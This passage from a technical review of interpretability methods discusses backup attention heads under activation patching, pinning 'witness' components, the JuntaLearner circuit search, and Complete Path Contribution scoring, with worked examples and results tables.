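| The other 118 | 1.44 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

The falls from replacing each group separately sum to 6.19, so the cross-interaction between the two groups is about −2.5. Replacing everything did less damage than replacing the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few extreme examples cannot explain the result.

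The other 118 heads help the model choose the right name when the circuit is working, but push it towards the wrong one when the circuit is replaced. Replacing these heads as well raises the logit difference by 1.08. The fall of 4.75 therefore includes the harmful effect of heads outside the circuit, so it does not measure the circuit's share of the task.

### Holding the backups still

When backup components hide a component's role, a researcher can stop them from responding. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, borrow this idea from the philosophy of causation. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. The bottle would have broken without her throw, because Billy's rock would have hit it. But if we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hits, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws.

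One method replaces a set of components and pins some later ones to their values in the unpatched run. The pinned components are called witnesses, a term unrelated to recanting witnesses. With no pinning, the main name movers in GPT-2 small scored only 0.14, while the backup name movers scored 0.74 as a group. Averaging over different choices of witnesses raised the main name movers' score to 1.16 and lowered the backups' to 0.60.

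The 2022 path-patching procedure holds later components fixed, which blocks the routes by which other heads could respond. The new method averages over many sets of witnesses because researchers rarely know in advance which heads would compensate.

Trying every set would take too long, so the researchers trained a search procedure, JuntaLearner, to find sets of heads with large joint effects. It starts with large sets, which can expose redundancy, and gradually shrinks them to separate the heads that matter from the rest. They compared it with exact one-at-a-time patching on five tasks in each of three models. Their measures gave extra weight to small circuits and had a maximum score of 1.

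| Method | Damage when the circuit is removed | Performance of the circuit alone | Damage to the task minus damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time removal effects | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

With one setting per model, accounting for interactions made almost no difference to the average scores. Tuning mainly helped find task-specific heads. Training on sets of heads improved the results in all three models, but pinning every available witness lowered all three scores in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, pinning them all improved only the task-specific score. So pinning can clarify the roles of known heads, but it doesn't reliably improve a search for unknown ones. The clearest practical gain was speed on the largest model, where the search took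 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching.

### Dividing the interaction among the paths

Complete Path Contribution, which Liu and colleagues introduced in November 2026, is the scoring method behind the path search described in the section on treeification. Its scores add up to the whole change in output, so they have to divide the interaction among the paths. The score of a path is

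C = ∫₀¹ (∂A_L/∂A_{L−1}) · … · (∂A₁/∂A₀) · (∂A₀/∂α) dα,

where A₀ is the path's input, A₁ to A_L are the activations along it, and α runs from 0 at a baseline input to 1 at the actual input.

In the two-layer network, suppose the input moves from 1 to 3. At input x, f₁ receives 3x, so its derivative is 6x. The derivative of f₀ is always 2. The sensitivity along the path through both is the product of these derivatives, 12x, and integrating it from 1 to 3 gives 48.

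| Path changed | Effect when the other paths carry 1 | Effect when the other paths carry 3 | Path contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | 40 | 56 | 48 |
| x₂ | 16 | 32 | 24 |
| x₁ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| x₀ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 62 | 94 | 78 |

Patching leaves out the interaction if the other paths keep the reference input, and counts it twice if they carry the counterfactual one. Path contribution assigns half of the interaction to each path. The shares then add up to the correct total, but no patching experiment on x₃ alone produces a change of 48. The score is a fair share of the total and does not predict what a particular intervention would do.

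Equal shares here also match the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each path's effect over every order in which the paths could change. The two can differ. If f₁ cubed its input instead of squaring it, the path through f₀ and f₁ would have a contribution of 468 and a Shapley value of 460. Liu and colleagues note that their score equals the earlier "influence paths" score, published in 2020. They add a consistent way to combine path scores into scores for edges, neurons or whole circuits, and an exact search for the strongest paths.

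They compared the method with path patching in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. One neuron in the first hidden layer was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3". It had 16,384 routes through the next two layers, and strong positive and negative contributions along them nearly cancelled, so a test of the whole neuron would have missed both.

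Liu and colleagues measured the effect of patching each of the 100 strongest of these paths in 3,001 contexts. In 3,000 of them, they set a random selection of the other 127 neurons in the same layer to their baseline values, and in the remaining one they set none of them to baseline. The path contributions stayed close to the patching effects, with differences much smaller than many of the variations between contexts.

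They then patched all the neuron's positive paths, all its negative paths, or all 16,384 paths together, for every combination of the ten digits and the ten output scores. The effects closely matched the corresponding sums of contributions.

This is good evidence that the scores predict patching results for that neuron, but it covers only a small part of the possible interactions. The contexts changed whole neurons in one layer but not the other paths through the neuron under study. The network is also much simpler than a language model, where attention multiplies signals from different paths.

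The result depends on the baseline, much as path patching depends on the counterfactual input. Liu and colleagues compared black, grey, white and average images as baselines. The strongest paths were largely the same, but on a few images nearly all of them changed sign. This happened when the neuron's activation on the image lay between its values on the two baselines being compared, so activation rose from one baseline to the image and fell from the other.

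Calculating a known path's contribution takes fairly little compute, but searching for the strongest paths can require a lot of memory. In the 12-layer network mentioned earlier, the search took 11 minutes and memory use peaked at 80 gigabytes. Storing the sensitivities between individual neurons in GPT-2 small could take 2.5 terabytes for a single pair of layers. Liu and colleagues tested the method on digit classifiers, an image transformer and a model of the mouse retina, but not on a language model.
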